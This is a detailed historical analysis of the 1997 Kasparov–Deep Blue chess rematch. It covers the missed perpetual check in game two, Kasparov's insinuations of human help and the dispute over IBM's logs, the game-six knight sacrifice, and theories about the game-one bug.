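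Kasparov had a better move, 45...Qe3. It leaves Black's bishop undefended but attacks White's bishop on e4 and brings the queen close to the white king. After 46.Qxd6 White is a bishop ahead and attacking the rook on b8, so Black moves the rook to e8. In Komodo 8's analysis, play continues 47.h4 h5 48.Bf3 Qc1+ 49.Kf2 Qd2+ 50.Be2 Qf4+ 51.Kg1 Qe3+. Black hopes for perpetual check, because White's pawns are too spread out to shelter the king well.

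Deep Blue missed this draw because the repetition was too many plies away. If 45.Ra6 is ply 1, White wins the bishop at ply 3. The next four plies are quiet moves, neither captures nor checks. The first check comes at ply 8 and the fourth at ply 14. A search that ends at ply 12 stops during the checks, with White a bishop ahead, so it gives White a high score. To score the line as a draw, the program must follow the checks until the position repeats, for every route the king could take. Deep Blue did follow forcing lines well past its nominal depth, as Albert Silver warns readers of the log, but here it first had to get through the quiet moves. Because 45...Qe3 appeared to lose a bishop, exchanging queens looked like Black's best defence.

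Schaeffer and Plaat say that the drawing line was slightly beyond the machine's search horizon and that "just a few more ply" would have found it. Searching even a few more plies can take a very long time. Hyatt remembered that Crafty scored the position at zero only after running for almost a day.

People on the internet found the draw within hours of the game. Hyatt, who was among them, recalled in the thread with Corbit that several of them worked all night with every computer they had to convince everyone else. Albert Silver describes grandmasters and computer experts working with the PC programs of the time. Kasparov's team waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had had a glass of wine. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he thought for five minutes and then agreed that he had missed a draw. He later said that he had never before resigned a drawn position. If he had found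 the draw and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

### Whether it really was a draw

Later analysis has not settled the question. The doubts concern White's attempts to escape the checks. In the most dangerous attempt, after 45...Qe3 46.Qxd6 Re8, White plays 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6 and lets Black take the bishop with 48...Qxe4. White then plays 49.d6, which attacks the rook and, by leaving d5, opens a line from White's queen to Black's. In 2007 someone using Rybka concluded that Black would then run out of checks and White's attack would continue.

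Ten years later, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL used Stockfish 8 to find a better defence. Black checks on b1, takes a pawn on f5 with another check, and then moves the rook out of danger to d7, where it blocks White's d-pawn. Stockfish scored the resulting position at 0.00. Another participant followed the line further and found no clear win for White, whose king remained too exposed.

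Members of the same thread disagreed about the draw, and so did their engines. One member insisted that White won in every variation and cited his own copy of Stockfish, which gave White a seven-pawn advantage in a king-and-pawn ending. Another member, Ignacio, ran the same ending through Komodo, Houdini and Stockfish and got 0.00 from all three. Uri Blass, a forum regular, had earlier disputed the draw. He thought that programs gave level scores because the material was level, while White kept a positional advantage that might still win, and he offered to play White in a slow correspondence game.

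Kasparov may also have changed his mind. According to a member of the 2017 thread, *Deep Thinking* says the position after 45.Ra6 was lost after all. Komodo 8 had given White 0.40 in its first four seconds, an advantage far too small to indicate a win. The Chessprogramming wiki calls the position "possibly drawn". Engine play by 2017 favours the draw, because a defence held against every specific winning attempt put forward. But these were computer searches from a complicated position with queens and rooks on the board, and none of them proves the draw.

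There is less doubt that Deep Blue had stronger moves. Komodo had White about two pawns ahead one move earlier and cut its estimate within a second after 45.Ra6. Albert Silver names 45.Ra1 as correct, and in the 2017 thread the exchange 45.Qxb6 also scored better than the move played. Soares, in *Deep Blue blunder*, and another forum member examined the check 45.Qd7+ with Rybka 3 for many hours. The score rose to more than two pawns in White's favour, but when they tried to play the position out, at least one apparent win turned into a draw. Soares supposed in the end that White was winning, but he was not sure. Deep Blue might also have avoided the problem a move earlier by answering the check with 44.Kh1 instead of 44.Kf1. In the thread with Corbit, Hyatt suggested that programs that chose 44.Kh1 did so by luck, because they did not understand what was at stake. Blass objected that if all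 good programs chose the move after a long search, it could not be luck, and their positional evaluation must favour it. Hyatt then agreed that the choice was almost certainly positional. Hsu accepted that 45.Ra6 was an error and called the part of his memoir about it "A Bad Move That Wins".

### Why Kasparov did not look for it

One explanation for the resignation is that Kasparov assumed Deep Blue would not have played 45.Ra6 if it allowed a draw, and so saw no point in searching for one. A participant in the thread with Hyatt ties this to game one. If Kasparov's team had taken 44...Rd1 for the product of extremely deep search, he would have overestimated how deeply the machine could calculate. The participant offered this as only a partial explanation for the resignation and added that Kasparov was still responsible for it.

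Kasparov's reasoning would have been sound if Deep Blue had searched as deeply as he assumed. If a machine searches every line to 40 plies, its decision to allow 45...Qe3 is good evidence that the move fails. But if it searches most lines to only 12 plies, that decision is not evidence against a perpetual check that begins at ply 8 and must run for many plies more. Against a human grandmaster, who might easily have overlooked something, Kasparov would have had more reason to try a last trick before resigning.

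There is little direct evidence that Kasparov reasoned this way. The best evidence is his remark to the audience on the day of game three that he could not understand how Deep Blue had missed the "easy" draw, which suggests he expected it to see such things. But he said this two days after game two, when others had already shown him the line. Several people and their computers had needed a night to establish the draw, so it cannot have looked easy on May 4, and Schaeffer and Plaat note drily that Kasparov missed it too.

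He also had ordinary reasons to resign. His position had been getting worse for 20 moves, he was about to lose a pawn, and the line that would have saved him began by giving up a bishop. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that he waited "with the rest of us for the end", and they mention nobody in his camp who thought he should play on. According to Hyatt, everyone believed the position was lost until the overnight analysis. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the resignation to humiliation, after a game in which his pieces had hardly left their first two ranks.

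Kasparov may have given up looking for a defence sooner because he trusted the machine, but he was tired and outplayed, and might have resigned this position against anyone. At lunch the next day he learned of the draw, which made the game harder for him to explain. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was simple, since 37.Be4 lay within Deep Blue's search horizon and the perpetual check lay beyond it. Kasparov could not accept that a player who found 37.Be4 had missed the perpetual check.

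## The charge of human help and what the computer's logs show

Kasparov first voiced his suspicion in public on May 6, when he came down to the auditorium after drawing game three. Asked whether he suspected human intervention at the critical moments of game two, he said it reminded him of the illegal goal that the footballer Diego Maradona scored against England in 1986 and credited to "the hand of God". Chabris quotes the remark in *Brave New Chess World*, an article for the Brazilian magazine Veja dated May 21.

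### What Kasparov said and when

The comparison to Maradona implies a foul, because he had used his hand. But Kasparov did not say who had helped Deep Blue or how. Schaeffer and Plaat understood him to be suggesting that human players might have made moves for the machine, and they recall that talk of cheating dominated the next day's press.

On May 10, after the draw in game five, Kasparov stayed in the playing room, protested, and demanded that the arbiter seal Deep Blue's logs so that he could examine them after the match. He then told the audience that he was not afraid to admit he was afraid, because Deep Blue made decisions "that still cannot be made by any computer".

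On May 11, after Kasparov lost the match, reporters asked him whether he was accusing IBM of cheating. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997) quotes his answer, "I have no idea what's happening behind the curtain," and reports that he added that it might have been an outstanding accomplishment by the computer. *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* (Chandrasekaran, 1997) reports him saying that there was probably no way to prove which moves were Deep Blue's. The same evening he said that a big corporation with unlimited resources had "many ways to achieve the result", which the Los Angeles Times (1997) also printed.

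Kasparov came closest to an open accusation on May 16. "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation," he said in an interview for *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). Yet in a Time magazine article dated May 26, *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he called game two an enigma and wrote that it might earn the Deep Blue team a Nobel Prize.

Kasparov suggested that either IBM had made a breakthrough and should explain it, or a person had helped Deep Blue. He never committed himself to the second explanation, so he insinuated human help without directly alleging it. The insinuation still left IBM having to show that no one had intervened.

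### Could one player have made both moves?

Kasparov argued by comparing two of Deep Blue's moves. After game three, he told the audience that only the top players in the world could find 37.Be4, and that the machine had missed a draw eight moves later.

The argument for human help has some force. If Deep Blue chose 37.Be4 by calculation, it must have searched far ahead in a quiet position, so it should also have found the series of checks it missed at move 45, since computers handle forcing lines best. If it chose the move by judgment, it had an ability that no other program was known to have. Human intervention at move 37 but not at move 45 would explain both moves.

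Chess programmers replied that the limit on Deep Blue's search depth explained both moves. To play 37.Be4, it only needed to find within 11 plies that the queen move was worth less than it had seemed. The drawing line, however, ran past the depth where its search stopped. The same program with the same settings would therefore choose 37.Be4 correctly and still miss the draw when choosing the other move.

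Move 45 is also hard to explain by human help. Exchanging queens would have won easily, as Kasparov said in a 2024 interview with the chess journalist Peter Doggers, *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, and a cautious grandmaster would probably have done so. A helper careful enough to stop the machine from going after pawns at move 37 must have looked away at move 45 or missed that the move allowed a draw. Missing the draw is possible, since everyone else seems to have missed it that afternoon.

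Kasparov also changed his mind about what the missed draw meant. Around game three he called it "very human", according to the Los Angeles Times of May 7. By May 11 he could not understand such an oversight in a powerful machine. If both a brilliant move and an oversight suggested human help, it is hard to say what moves in that game could have counted as evidence against it.

In 2024 Kasparov gave Doggers a more technical version of his complaint. He remembered IBM explaining that Deep Blue could have won two or three pawns but the line was "too dangerous", and he had objected that "too dangerous" is a human evaluation. If the machine counted plus 300 for three extra pawns, he wanted to see the minus 250 for the danger.

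A chess program's score combines material and danger in one number, so the program rejects a move if its line ends even slightly lower than another move's line. It does not need to find anything worth minus 250. In the log for move 37, the queen move never scored anywhere near plus 300.

### The denials

Chung-Jen Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said after game six that the computer had no human help during the games. Campbell admitted he was livid about Kasparov's suggestions. Patrick Wolff, a grandmaster and former American champion, told Chandrasekaran that the charge was "nonsense" and that there was no evidence of tampering. According to Chabris, the official appeals committee and almost all independent observers also found it baseless.

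The committee's opinion would be more convincing if IBM had not been paying for the event. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity, but they pointed out that IBM was both sponsor and opponent, so it paid everyone who was supposed to be impartial. They added that this had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov told Doggers that the earlier match differed because the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had organised it. The association still supplied the officials in 1997, but IBM ran the event.

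Ken Thompson, who had built the chess machine Belle, watched over the computer in both matches. Kasparov accepted this but said that even an expert like Thompson could do nothing if the machine crashed and the operators restarted it. He remembered this happening more than once, but the only game he named was a game four, so the crashes do not help to explain 37.Be4, which was played in game two.

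IBM had also been secretive about its helpers. According to Fine's *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, the New York Times reported on the day of game six that IBM had hired more grandmasters but denied that they were assisting. Kasparov joked that there might be more players on the bench who were "too shy to show up". Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, where the project began, said it was highly unusual to develop research "under such a cloak of secrecy". A week later the newspaper named three grandmasters who had joined Benjamin for the last two months to work on the openings: Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian.

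Their work was legal, as were changes to the program between games. Such changes could explain why, in Kasparov's words, the computer "stopped making those mistakes" after game one. He found this explanation hard to believe too, writing in Time that any tweak to a program normally needs weeks of testing. Campbell had given much the same reason for not changing Deep Blue during the 1996 match.

Some chess fans suspected that Benjamin had chosen the moves himself. He answered them in 2015 in the comments under Albert Silver's article on the game. He confirmed that the team had made some changes between games but called the idea of adjustments during a game "complete nonsense". He described the affair as embarrassing for Kasparov and said he was still waiting for an apology.

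### How the logs came out

IBM made concessions on the logs gradually. On May 10, the day Kasparov demanded that the arbiter seal them, the company agreed to place a copy with a neutral party. According to Fine, the programmers promised to seal each day's printouts but not to show them to Kasparov later. On May 11 IBM said it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Chandrasekaran reported Tan as saying that portions might eventually appear in scientific journals, while Weber reported Tan as saying that the logs would appear in journals soon.

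Kasparov had received the log of game two by May 21, when Chabris's article appeared. His spokesman said that it lacked the information they needed to reach a conclusion. In Time, Kasparov complained that he still did not have "the complete printouts that I requested". Benjamin wrote in 2015 that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match. The two accounts can both be true if he saw only some of them. Albert Silver records that IBM published the logs of all six games on its website in 2000, in a raw version and a tidied one.

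During the match IBM had a good reason to refuse to release the logs, since they would have shown Kasparov how Deep Blue assessed positions he might want to reach again. That reason was much weaker after the match ended on May 11. Benjamin said IBM didn't think publication was important because "nobody cared other than a bunch of conspiracy theorists". But the world champion had publicly asked for the logs more than once, and IBM had told reporters that it might publish them.

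The spokesman's complaint had some merit. The log leaves out the lines Deep Blue rejected, so it does not show why the machine switched moves at move 37. Benjamin conceded that the logs were of limited use even to the programmers. IBM probably had no fuller record, because the machine printed only its main line.

### What a log can prove

Benjamin argued that the logs show each move as the machine's principal variation just before it played the move. If the files are genuine, nobody overruled the program after its search. The last move of game one should be an exception, because Hsu and Campbell both describe a bug that replaced the program's choice at the last second.

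The entries typed into the raw files seem to record Kasparov's moves, with at least one exception. The log for Deep Blue's tenth move in game one contains "s 120", which isn't a chess move and may have been a time setting. On that move the program switched from 10...e5 to 10...h6. Nunn thought 10...h6 was "worse than useless", so the switch is weak evidence of human interference.

Someone arguing with Benjamin replied that IBM could easily have added the moves before printing the logs. IBM waited three years to publish the files, although Kasparov had the game-two log by late May 1997 and IBM gave Benjamin copies the same year. In a 2008 forum discussion, *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, a member called sje was sure that nobody had cheated but thought IBM should have shown the log live, on a web page or on monitors for the observers. Nobody could then have rewritten it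 unnoticed. A sealed copy from the day of the game would have worked nearly as well, because anyone could have compared it with the files published in 2000. No such comparison seems to have been made public.

The logs would have been hard to forge. The clock readings had to be consistent, and they do fit what Kasparov's own helpers remembered about a long pause at move 35. The searches also had to look real. To explain 37.Be4, a forger would have had to invent a fail low that other programs later reproduced.

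Crafty later did so at move 37. In the 2008 discussion, Dann Corbit posted a test of the engine Toga that gives similar evidence for move 36, where Deep Blue exchanged pawns with 36.axb5 instead of going after pawns with its queen.

| Depth | Time | Toga's preferred move | Score in pawns | What happens in the expected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 seconds | 36.Qb6 | 1.74 | White keeps the queen active and plays Be4 |
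| 17 | 41 seconds | 36.Qb6 | 0.87 | White takes a second pawn, and Black's queen reaches e5 and then gives check on h2 |
| 20 | about 3 minutes | 36.Qb6 | 0.71 | White's queen goes back to f2 without the second pawn |
| 20 | about 4 minutes | 36.axb5 | 0.81 | White exchanges pawns and plays Be4 |
| 26 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 36.axb5 | 0.80 | White exchanges pawns and plays Be4 |

At depth 17, Toga found the counterplay that Nunn had described in 1997, the danger that Kasparov thought only a human could sense. The counterplay lowered Toga's score for White, but White was still ahead. Three plies deeper, the program switched to 36.axb5 and kept that move for the rest of the run.

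Other programs did not all choose the same move. Mader's two engines still chose 36.Qb6 after many hours, although their scores for it fell in the same way. Hyatt wrote that after 24-hour searches one version of Crafty chose 36.axb5 and another 36.Qb6, depending on how each weighed the king's safety against a pawn. So the choice was close, and small differences between programs could decide it.

Within a week of the match, Kasparov's own computer adviser, Friedel, gave some evidence that Deep Blue had chosen its own moves. He said that the chess program Fritz reproduced 80 percent of them within about a minute, and most of the others when given six or eight hours. Fritz could not find perhaps 1 percent, even after he and Kasparov gave it substantial clues. That would be two or three of the roughly 260 moves Deep Blue made in the match. Friedel attributed them to Deep Blue's software rather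 than a hidden grandmaster. "It's the programming," he said, and he wanted the same for Fritz.

A sceptic in the 2008 discussion correctly objected that a later program's choice of a move does not prove that Deep Blue chose it in 1997. But Kasparov's case for a human helper rested on the claim that no computer would play this way, and he had no witness, message or suspicious log entry to support it. Since ordinary programs play the same moves for reasons anyone can follow on a screen, a human helper is hardly needed to explain them.

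Chess programmers had seen a similar dispute before. At the 1986 world computer championship, Hans Berliner, whose program HiTech lost to Hyatt's Cray Blitz, claimed that Hyatt's side had cheated, because no program would give up a bishop for a knight "for nothing". Cray Blitz had in fact gained a passed pawn, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop, and it eventually decided the game. Thompson then announced that Belle would have played the move, another programmer said the same of his program, and even a microcomputer found it. This account comes from Hyatt, whom Berliner had accused. Still, Berliner knew much more about chess programs than Kasparov did, and even he mistook the limits of his own program for the limits of all programs.

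### Why there was no third match

Many sceptics wanted IBM to set up the position on the same machine, with the same settings, and let people watch what it played. This would have been better evidence than a log, though less decisive than they assumed. Hsu had said that Deep Blue might choose differently when run twice from the same position. Its evaluations of the two candidates at move 37 differed by only five hundredths of a pawn, so it could have played 37.Be4 in the game without human help and then 37.Qb6 in the demonstration. Several runs would have shown how often it played the bishop move.

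IBM never offered another match. In May, Kasparov challenged the company to ten games over 20 days, winner take all, to be played that autumn. He wanted an independent organiser and, in advance, the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent. Tan said another match was worth considering, but the team would not commit to one. "There are a lot of great chess players," Hoane said. IBM had turned Kasparov down and given the machine other work in medicine and finance by October 4, when Keene (1997) reported the decision in *Blue funk*. A spokesperson said it was "time to move on" and compared the win to climbing Mount Everest.

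Benjamin said that IBM had nothing to gain from another match and wanted to use expensive hardware for something else. Kasparov gave Doggers a similar explanation. He thought that he would probably have won, and that even a draw would have been a disaster for a company that had already beaten the world champion. IBM would have had good commercial reasons to refuse another match whether or not it had cheated, so the refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

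Dismantling Deep Blue kept the suspicion alive, because when IBM published the logs in 2000, nobody could check them against the machine's play. IBM had also presented the match as research, which weakened its case that the result needed no repetition. In the 2015 comments, several readers treated the rise in IBM's share price and the quick dismantling of the machine as proof of cheating. One reader who criticised IBM freely still thought cheating unlikely, because the company already had its publicity, could try again the next year, and would have risked an insider selling the story.

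Keene later told Wired, in remarks quoted by HackerNoon, that he thought IBM had bent the rules but "didn't actually cheat". In his view, the company had used every resource of the rule book to put Kasparov at a disadvantage.

### What Kasparov withdrew

Kasparov gave up the charge in *Deep Thinking*. He wrote that his honest answer to whether Deep Blue cheated had always been "I don't know", but that after 20 years of "soul-searching, revelations, and analysis", it was now "no". Schaeffer, one of the two computer scientists who had reported on the match, reviewed the book in *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (2017). He called it a big surprise that Kasparov also apologised for his actions in several places.

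Kasparov's answers on May 11, 1997, can fairly be summarized as "I don't know." His remark about Maradona came closer to an accusation of cheating, because that goal was a well-known handball.

He did not withdraw his complaints about how IBM had behaved. In the book he is still angry about the refused rematch and calls science "the real victim of this betrayal". In 2024 he told Doggers that he had made peace with IBM and had taken part in many events with the company, and then repeated his grievances. IBM had promised him access to Deep Blue's games, but the contract covered only games from official competitions, and the machine had played none. He blamed himself for not reading the fine print. He also cited a book by Illescas for the claim that IBM had replaced the guard near his rest room with one who spoke Russian and could understand what he and Dokhoian said.

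He still did not accept IBM's account of 37.Be4, which he remembered taking 14 minutes. The log shows a little over three. When Doggers mentioned that Hsu had attributed the missed draw to a bug, Kasparov answered that "somehow all these bugs work in their favor". Doggers pointed out that this one might have lost Deep Blue the game. The log for 45.Ra6 shows an ordinary search with a steady score, so the search horizon explains the error without a bug. Kasparov said, "I say this, they say that," and repeated neither the charge of human help nor his retraction.

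## Game six: the knight sacrifice Kasparov did not expect

Kasparov and Deep Blue began the last game on May 11 with 2½ points each. Kasparov had Black and resigned after 19 moves. He went wrong at move 7, when he let the machine give up a knight for a pawn and a lasting attack. Most observers thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. He later said he had expected a computer to reject the sacrifice. Deep Blue's team had stored the move in advance, so the machine played it without searching.

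### The move 7...h6

Kasparov answered 1.e4 with 1...c6, the Caro-Kann Defence, a solid opening that he rarely played. In *1997 Rematch*, the match commentator Seirawan called this a great disappointment because he had hoped for the sharper Sicilian Defence, which Kasparov played so well. Schaeffer and Plaat report a commentator's observation that both of Kasparov's losses came in favourite openings of his rival Anatoly Karpov. Kasparov had studied those openings mostly to beat them with White.

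Both sides followed standard theory for the first six moves. They exchanged Black's d-pawn for White's e-pawn, which left a white knight on e4. Kasparov brought his knights to d7 and f6 and moved his e-pawn to e6. Deep Blue moved its advanced knight on to g5, put a bishop on d3 and, with its seventh move, brought its other knight to f3. Black normally plays 7...Bd6 here and then attacks the knight on g5 with 8...h6, but Kasparov played 7...h6 at once.

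The knight's main choices are then to go back to e4 or to take the pawn on e6, where Black's f-pawn can recapture. The pawns on f7 and h7 used to guard g6, but once they stand on e6 and h6, White's bishop can land on g6 with check. Black's king has to move, so it can no longer castle, the move that takes the king to safety behind its pawns. Black is ahead by a knight for a pawn, but his king is stuck among pieces that have not yet come out. After the normal 7...Bd6, the king could escape to f8, which the bishop has left, and the bishop would also cover f4, a square that White's other bishop used in this game.

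Black had a reason to play 7...h6 on purpose. If the knight retreats, Seirawan's main line runs 8.Ne4 Nxe4 9.Bxe4 Nf6 10.Bd3 c5, and Black is comfortable. His bishop is still on f8, so it can reach c5 in one move instead of two. Seirawan considered the capture on e6 White's only chance of an advantage.

### How the game ended

Deep Blue played 8.Nxe6. Seirawan wrote that Kasparov looked as if lightning had hit him, held his head in his hands and quickly banged down his next move. That move, 8...Qe7, was a known mistake. Seirawan, who played the Caro-Kann himself, thought Black had to take the knight and put the queen on c7, which leaves Black with a difficult position but an extra piece. In Seirawan's database, White had won every game with 8...Qe7, because the queen blocks in the bishop on f8.

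Joe Hoane, who was moving the pieces for Deep Blue, was so nervous that at move 10 he began to put the wrong bishop on g6, an illegal move. A human player who touches a piece normally has to move it, but that rule did not apply to the operators.

After 9.O-O fxe6 10.Bg6+ Kd8 11.Bf4, Kasparov played 11...b5, a new move in a known position. The commentators told the audience that he must have prepared it and that his head-shaking was an act. Kasparov wanted to stop White's c-pawn from driving a knight off d5. But the move gave White a target, and 12.a4 opened the a-file for a rook that had not moved.

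Seirawan suggested 11...a5 instead, followed by ...a4. He reasoned that a computer would readily win a queen for a rook and a bishop, and that this exchange would relieve Black if the queenside was still closed. So even after game two, his advice relied on the machine taking whatever material it could.

Deep Blue did make that exchange, but only after opening lines towards Black's king. It played 17.Bf5 exf5 18.Rxe7 Bxe7 and then 19.c4, and Kasparov resigned. He was ahead on material, 27 points to 26 by the usual count. But if he took the pawn on c4, White's queen would recapture and threaten the king, and one natural reply, 20...Kb7, would allow checkmate on a6. His other defence, 19...Nb4, also left White much better. Seirawan still thought the resignation premature, and said Kasparov had no fighting spirit left.

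The game took 65 minutes, according to Chabris, and Kasparov's mother, who usually watched every move of his important matches, arrived almost half an hour late. Kasparov told Doggers that, according to Illescas, the IBM team had strict orders to offer a draw at move 20. In Philadelphia the year before, the team had refused Kasparov's draw offer in an equal position and then lost. If the story about the orders is true, a dull opening might have let Kasparov draw the match 3–3.

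### A slip or a bet

Most people who wrote about the game in May 1997 thought Kasparov had made a slip. Seirawan concluded from Kasparov's face that he had changed the order of his moves and fallen into a well-known trap. The columnist in The Independent wrote that he "simply forgot" to play 7...Bd6 first. Schaeffer and Plaat thought it unlikely that he had entered the line on purpose with a refutation ready. They too relied on his expression of horror, and noted that he had not commented on the move.

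Chabris had better evidence. He reported that Kasparov's spokesman had confirmed that Kasparov accidentally switched one prepared move for another. This is the only statement from Kasparov's side that year about why he played 7...h6, although Chabris neither names nor quotes the spokesman.

Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, disagreed, writing that the champion had "voluntarily" entered a virtually hopeless variation in a state of psychological collapse. Keene knew that Kasparov was familiar with the trap, because the two had condemned 7...h6 in an openings manual they published together in 1989. Kasparov had also played the variation himself as White. He therefore did not play the move out of ignorance, but a tired expert can still play a familiar sequence in the wrong order.

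Kasparov's remarks after the game fit either explanation. He told the press that he could have resigned once the computer took on e6, he hadn't felt like playing, and the earlier games had scared him. After game five, he had told his trainers that the match was over.

Kasparov explained why he played 7...h6 in a video for The New Yorker while promoting his memoir, *Deep Thinking*. *What is Garry up to?* (Peterson, 2018) partly transcribes the video. Kasparov said he had known that the move could provoke a very strong sacrifice, but that machines did not give up a piece for a pawn "without having a concrete outcome in sight". He also assumed that the capture was not among the moves IBM's grandmasters had stored, so he expected the knight to go back to e4.

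In 2024 he told Doggers much the same thing, less confidently. "I just believed it would never take on e6," he said, but added that he still did not understand why he had chosen a line from which he could expect only equality.

Kasparov did not expect the sacrifice partly because he remembered seeing a program answer 7...h6 by moving the knight back to e4. He connected this with "not the most helpful" advice from Friedel. Doggers cites the International Master Malcolm Pein, who said Kasparov's team was convinced that Deep Blue took its opening moves from ChessGenius, a popular commercial program, and sent him to buy a copy. Pein told them he was completely certain that Deep Blue did not use ChessGenius's moves, and said they "misled themselves".

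Hsu, too, had suggested in his 2002 memoir, long before the New Yorker video, that the move was a deliberate anti-computer choice. Hsu thought Kasparov expected to benefit whatever the machine did, because it would either lose time by retreating or sacrifice the knight and then handle the attack badly. He was guessing as a member of the opposing team, and his account differs from Kasparov's claim that he thought the capture would never come. Still, the idea that the move was a bet did not originate in Kasparov's later interviews.

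The look on Kasparov's face, which persuaded many people in 1997, does not show which explanation is right, because he would have been horrified either to notice that he had played the wrong move or to lose a bet on what the computer would do. His quick, poor reply, 8...Qe7, is evidence against the theory that he had prepared a refutation, but not against the bet, since he had no need to prepare for the capture if he was sure the knight would retreat.

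A deliberate bet seems somewhat more likely than a slip. It fits how Kasparov had tried to play throughout the match, and Pein remembers Kasparov's team holding the mistaken belief that such a bet would depend on. But Pein does not mention 7...h6, and only Kasparov connects the program to that move. A recollection from 20 years later may also make a hasty decision sound more reasoned than it was, and a failed gamble is perhaps easier to admit than a beginner's accident. The spokesman's statement is the best evidence for a slip because he spoke within days, but he may have had reasons to prefer that explanation while Kasparov was publicly demanding another match and insisting that the machine was weak.

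### A move from the opening book

Chess programs usually start a game from an opening book, a file of positions with a move to play in each. As long as the current position is in the file, the program can play the stored move without searching. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, Deep Blue's book contained over 4,000 positions and 700,000 grandmaster games.

Kasparov was probably right about what the search would have done. Taking on e6 gives up a knight for a pawn, a loss of two points. In return, Black's king is exposed and his pieces are badly placed, but White may need many quiet moves to exploit this, far more than a search of about 12 plies covers. Programs of the time handled the attack poorly, and some reportedly had instructions never to start it. A modern engine finds 8.Nxe6 without an opening book, but a 1997 search would have chosen it only if it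 evaluated White's attack very generously.

Kasparov misjudged Deep Blue's opening book. His bet could work only if the book lacked the position after 7...h6, which was improbable because the trap was in the standard manual and, by Seirawan's account, the capture was the only good reply. IBM had several grandmasters working on openings, and Schaeffer and Plaat counted Deep Blue's extensive opening preparation among the themes already visible in game one. But if Kasparov's team believed that Deep Blue copied ChessGenius, they could expect it to retreat to e4 as that program did.

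Accounts differ on when the team programmed the move. A chess column in the Cape Argus (2024) quotes Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters who prepared the openings, as saying that the team instructed Deep Blue "that morning" to take on e6 without checking its database if Kasparov played ...h6. Kasparov cited a similar passage from Illescas's book to Doggers, in which Benjamin told Illescas to analyse the position on the morning of the game. Kasparov found this suspicious because he had never played the line as Black, and he asked why anyone would study it that day without "some kind of prescience".

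Doggers replied that Hsu and Benjamin had both written that 8.Nxe6 had already been in the book weeks earlier. He had also asked Illescas, who agreed with Benjamin in an email and said that Benjamin "knew better about the Caro–Kann". Doggers took this as a sign that the original story might not be true at all. Kasparov only said, "But it's there, you know."

Two members of the team therefore agree on the earlier date, and the third has deferred to one of them. Hsu and Benjamin had a reason to prefer the earlier date, because it removes any suggestion that the team knew what Kasparov was planning. The accounts may also be closer than they look, since an instruction not to check the database could have been a last-minute setting for a move already in the book.

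Even if the team did enter the move that morning, it did not need inside information to do so. Kasparov had answered 1.e4 with 1...c6 in game four, four days earlier, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. He left the Caro-Kann with 2...d6, but a team about to play White again had good reason to check what would happen if he stayed in it. The trap is one move away from the main line, so anyone reviewing that line for an hour would probably have looked at it.

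Grandmasters had chosen 8.Nxe6 before game six began, and Seirawan reminded his readers that Deep Blue "was told to sacrifice a Knight". The rules allowed such preparation for both game two and game six, because the team could change the program between games. In game two, people had set the weights in the evaluation function, but the log shows that the search dropped 37.Qb6 and arrived at 37.Be4 by itself.

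According to the Cape Argus, Deep Blue was out of its opening book by 11.Bf4, so it found the rest of the attack by search, including 12.a4 and the bishop move that won the queen. Seirawan found both moves typical of a computer. 12.a4 scored well because it advanced a pawn and brought a rook into play, and the bishop move came from calculation.

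## Did the faulty move in game one cost Kasparov the match

Before game six, grandmasters had stored in Deep Blue the knight sacrifice that would beat Kasparov. Since 2012, however, many accounts have traced his defeat to the end of game one, when a bug made Deep Blue play 44...Rd1. Most of them rely on chapter 9 of Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*. The blogger tonysmaths wrote that Silver "presents Deep Blue's triumph as the result of a programming error".

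### Silver's explanation, step by step

The explanation has five steps, and each depends on the one before it.

| Step | Who supports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A bug made Deep Blue play 44...Rd1. | Hsu and Campbell | First-hand, from two members of the team |
| 2. Kasparov's camp took the move for very deep calculation. | Friedel, Hsu, Silver and Campbell | At most one witness; the others heard about it |
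| 3. Kasparov therefore overrated the machine in game two. | Silver | Inference; Kasparov denies it |
| 4. He therefore resigned a drawn position. | Campbell and Silver | Inference, which Campbell calls a theory |
| 5. The missed draw broke his confidence, and he collapsed in game six. | Kasparov, on his distress after game two | First-hand for the distress, inference for game six |

Campbell claimed less than most people who repeat the story do. MacSurfer quotes him telling Silver that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". Two years later he told Foo that Kasparov might have missed the draw because he assumed the machine could not make a mistake that allowed one. He called this "my theory" and added, "I don't know if this is true or not." In his recorded words, he does not claim that the bug affected anything after the resignation. Foo, summarising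 him, added that the rest of the match was "a landslide".

Even if each step is fairly likely, the whole explanation may not be. If each of the four steps after the bug has a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent.

### What Kasparov's camp made of the move

The retellings disagree about what Kasparov's camp concluded on the night of May 3. In the usual version, his helpers decided that Deep Blue had calculated that every other move lost too. Boyd's 2015 radio essay, *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, describes Kasparov wondering whether the computer had thrown the game to confuse him, then deciding that it was trying to tempt him into a long, losing sequence of moves. These conclusions are different, because a machine that has found all its moves losing is not setting a trap. Boyd lists only Silver's chapter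 as a source, and the trap may have been added in the retelling.

Boyd also says Kasparov reached his conclusion with the help of a chess program, which is plausible. Someone at a computer can play a line forward move by move and reach positions far deeper than a single search would. Kasparov's helpers could have learned this way that 44...Rf5 also lost, and then assumed that Deep Blue had found the same thing in three minutes.

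In 2012, Hyatt reportedly first took 44...Rd1 to be perhaps the best move Deep Blue saw, which makes such a mistake easier to believe. His opponent in the forum thread drew the same conclusion, and recalled that Hyatt had at first thought a serious bug about as likely as a coin landing on its edge.

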